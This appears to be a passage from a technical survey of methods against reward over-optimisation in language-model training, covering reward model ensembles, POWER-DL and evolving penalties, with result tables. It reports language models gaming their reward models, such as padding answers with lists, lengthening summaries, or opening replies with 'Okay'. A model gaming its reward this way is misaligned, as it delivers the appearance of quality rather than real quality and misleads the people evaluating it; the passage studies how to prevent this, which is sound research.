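Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the reward for answers on which they disagree. Suppose five reward models all score one answer at about 2 and score another at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6, because of a single extreme score. Using the lowest score instead of the average reduces its reward to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average reduces it to −2.5 and leaves the first answer's reward almost unchanged.

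Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a larger reward model's score as the measure of true quality, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the win/loss labels. With best-of-$n$ sampling, neither rule led to over-optimisation, even when labels were reversed. Simply averaging the reward models' scores did lead to over-optimisation when labels were reversed.

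In reinforcement learning, the two rules reduced over-optimisation on their own but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality reached.

These ensembles shared one pretrained model and differed only in the random seed used for reward training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also built ensembles from five separately pretrained models. They used the reward models to pick the best of many summaries. With a single reward model, the chosen summaries had a win rate over the starting model of 85.3% on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining.

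Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate gaming. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but reinforcement learning against an ensemble raised the share to about half. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models had learned to favour these features, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. This also limits designs that need less compute, such as the shared model with several output layers that *UMM-RM* (2025) describes, because their members have even more in common.

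The label format affects how developers build an ensemble. A Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero, so the lowest of several models' rewards is meaningless until developers align the models' zero points. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by pulling the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Their factuality reward models, trained on labels for individual examples, didn't need this step. But language models trained against those reward models still gamed them by writing shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label format.

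### POWER-DL and labels that move

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) traces two kinds of reward hacking to answers that appear rarely in the data. In Type I hacking, a poor answer wins by luck and training promotes it. In Type II hacking, a good answer that the initial model already favours loses by luck and training suppresses it. Such luck is common under the Bradley–Terry model, where an answer whose true reward is 1 lower than its rival's still wins 27% of the time.

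They prove that DPO, IPO and χPO can all suffer from both problems. In their examples, with three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, the trained model falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 (Type I) or 0.1 (Type II). The probability of this is at least 10%, however large the dataset.

An accurate score would prevent these mistakes by showing that the lucky winner was worse. Scores may therefore help with rare answers if they are less noisy than win/loss labels, but they cannot provide information about answers missing from the data.

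Rashidinejad and Tian keep the win/loss labels and change the training. The first part of their method, POWER, looks for a model that does well even under an unfavourable reward function, provided that function fits the data. In practice, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l)}{|y_l|}+\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|},$$

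where $|y|$ is the length of an answer. The last term trains the model to imitate winning answers. Every recorded win contributes to it, so an answer with one lucky win counts for little beside answers with many wins. This protects against Type I hacking in their example, but not against Type II.

The second part, dynamic labels (DL), addresses Type II hacking. Each recorded win starts with a label of 1. During training, the label moves towards the model's current estimate $p$ of the chance that this answer wins:

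$$l_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,l + \gamma\,p.$$

In a simplified version, the training signal for the pair is proportional to $l-p$, the gap between the label and the model's estimate, so it falls to zero when they are equal. How far each moves before then depends on how often the pair appears. Suppose the model initially gives the recorded winner a 30% chance. If the pair is common enough for the data to act ten times as strongly as the label update, the label and the estimate meet at 79%. If the pair is so rare that the data act only a hundredth as strongly as the label update, they meet at about 30%, so the model's estimate hardly changes.

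The moving label is a continuous target, but no judge has to provide a score. It measures how far training should trust a win rather than how much better the winner is. The theory treats each answer separately, but most pairs in real data appear only once. The method therefore relies on similar pairs reinforcing one another, which the theorem does not cover.

The table compares DPO with POWER-DL on Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

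| Training data | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing answers | 18.5 / 10.0 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2 prompts, initial model's answers | 40.9 / 29.6 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, existing answers | 22.5 / 13.3 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, initial model's answers | 44.2 / 38.4 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

The largest gains over DPO, 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, came in the setting with about 7,000 pairs of existing answers. Most of that improvement came from POWER, and the moving labels added 2 to 2.5 points. SimPO, an earlier method that also adjusts for length but has neither the imitation term nor moving labels, gained 6.8 points over DPO on AlpacaEval in the same setting. So the protections against thin coverage can explain only part of the improvement.

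Both benchmarks use language models as judges, so a gain shows that a new judge preferred the trained model's answers. The benchmarks don't show whether quality rose and then fell during training, or how it changed with KL divergence. A model could also improve its win rate by exploiting a bias that the judge shares with the training data, and AlpacaEval corrects only for length. Tests with checkable answers are more informative. In the setting with the largest gains, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 4.6 points with DPO and by 0.6 with POWER-DL. This fits the claim that POWER-DL training does less damage, but DPO improved mathematics accuracy in the other three settings.

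χPO had mixed results in the same tests. It did much worse than DPO on existing answers from other models, and about as well or better on AlpacaEval when the initial model had written the answers. Its theory assumes that the reference model wrote the data. The winners and losers in all four settings came from ratings or reward-model scores, so Rashidinejad and Tian could have tested training on score gaps as well, but they used only the wins.

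### Penalties that change during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for gaming during training. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a reward model trained on win/loss labels and subtracts 0.5 for each listed bad habit in an answer. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards and may add one new penalty. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

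They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counselling and on creative writing, and measured quality with separate benchmarks.

| Task | Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

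The penalties raised the peak and made the fall after it smaller. Without them, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling results in the table, which could favour the method. However, a different judge found a similar advantage.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 win/loss pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted the discovered habits. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the language model learned mostly different exploits, so one round of better labels was not enough to stop the exploitation. Evolving penalties are also limited, because they can target a habit only after it has appeared in the sampled answers.

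### Fresh judgments, with and without scores

Collecting fresh judgments of the current model's answers, as the online version of IPO does, addresses thin coverage most directly, but it is expensive, especially when people do the judging.

No published experiment seems to have trained matched models on win/loss labels and on scores, with and without one of these defences, and tracked true quality past its peak. Fisch and colleagues came fairly close by adding a pessimistic penalty both to DPO and to distillation from reward models, but they did not measure the fall in quality after the peak. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* comes closest for fresh judgments. It defined true quality as the score from a 340-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts, as judged by that reward model.

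| Training signal | Answers | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins (DPO) | Stored | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Score gaps, soft labels | Stored | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Score gaps, squared error | Stored | 63.8% | 73.4% |
| Score gaps, soft labels | Fresh | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Score gaps, squared error | Fresh | 74.8% | 76.1% |

On stored answers, training on score gaps had no clear advantage over training on wins, even though the scores were correct by definition. Both methods that used the gaps did better with fresh answers. The comparison doesn't include DPO with wins on fresh answers. That would be easy to run because, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes, DPO doesn't depend on how the answers were generated.

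The researchers also replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the stored preferences. When this model scored fresh answers, win rates were only 52% to 59%. The learned reward kept rising while true quality fell, even though both losses had finite targets based on score gaps. Fresh answers are therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation if an old, flawed reward model scores them.

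The closest comparison with pessimism is theoretical. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a pessimistic learner, which lowers its estimate of an answer's quality when it has few judgments of that answer. With ratings, this method can fail even when the best answer has many judgments, because rare, very large rating errors can outweigh the deduction. The corresponding method for comparisons succeeds if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.

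Much of that advantage comes from assuming that comparisons are unbiased. When Ji and colleagues give both formats the same bias in a case with two answers, ratings need fewer judgments than comparisons, as long as the standard deviation of the rating noise is at most twice the length of the scale.
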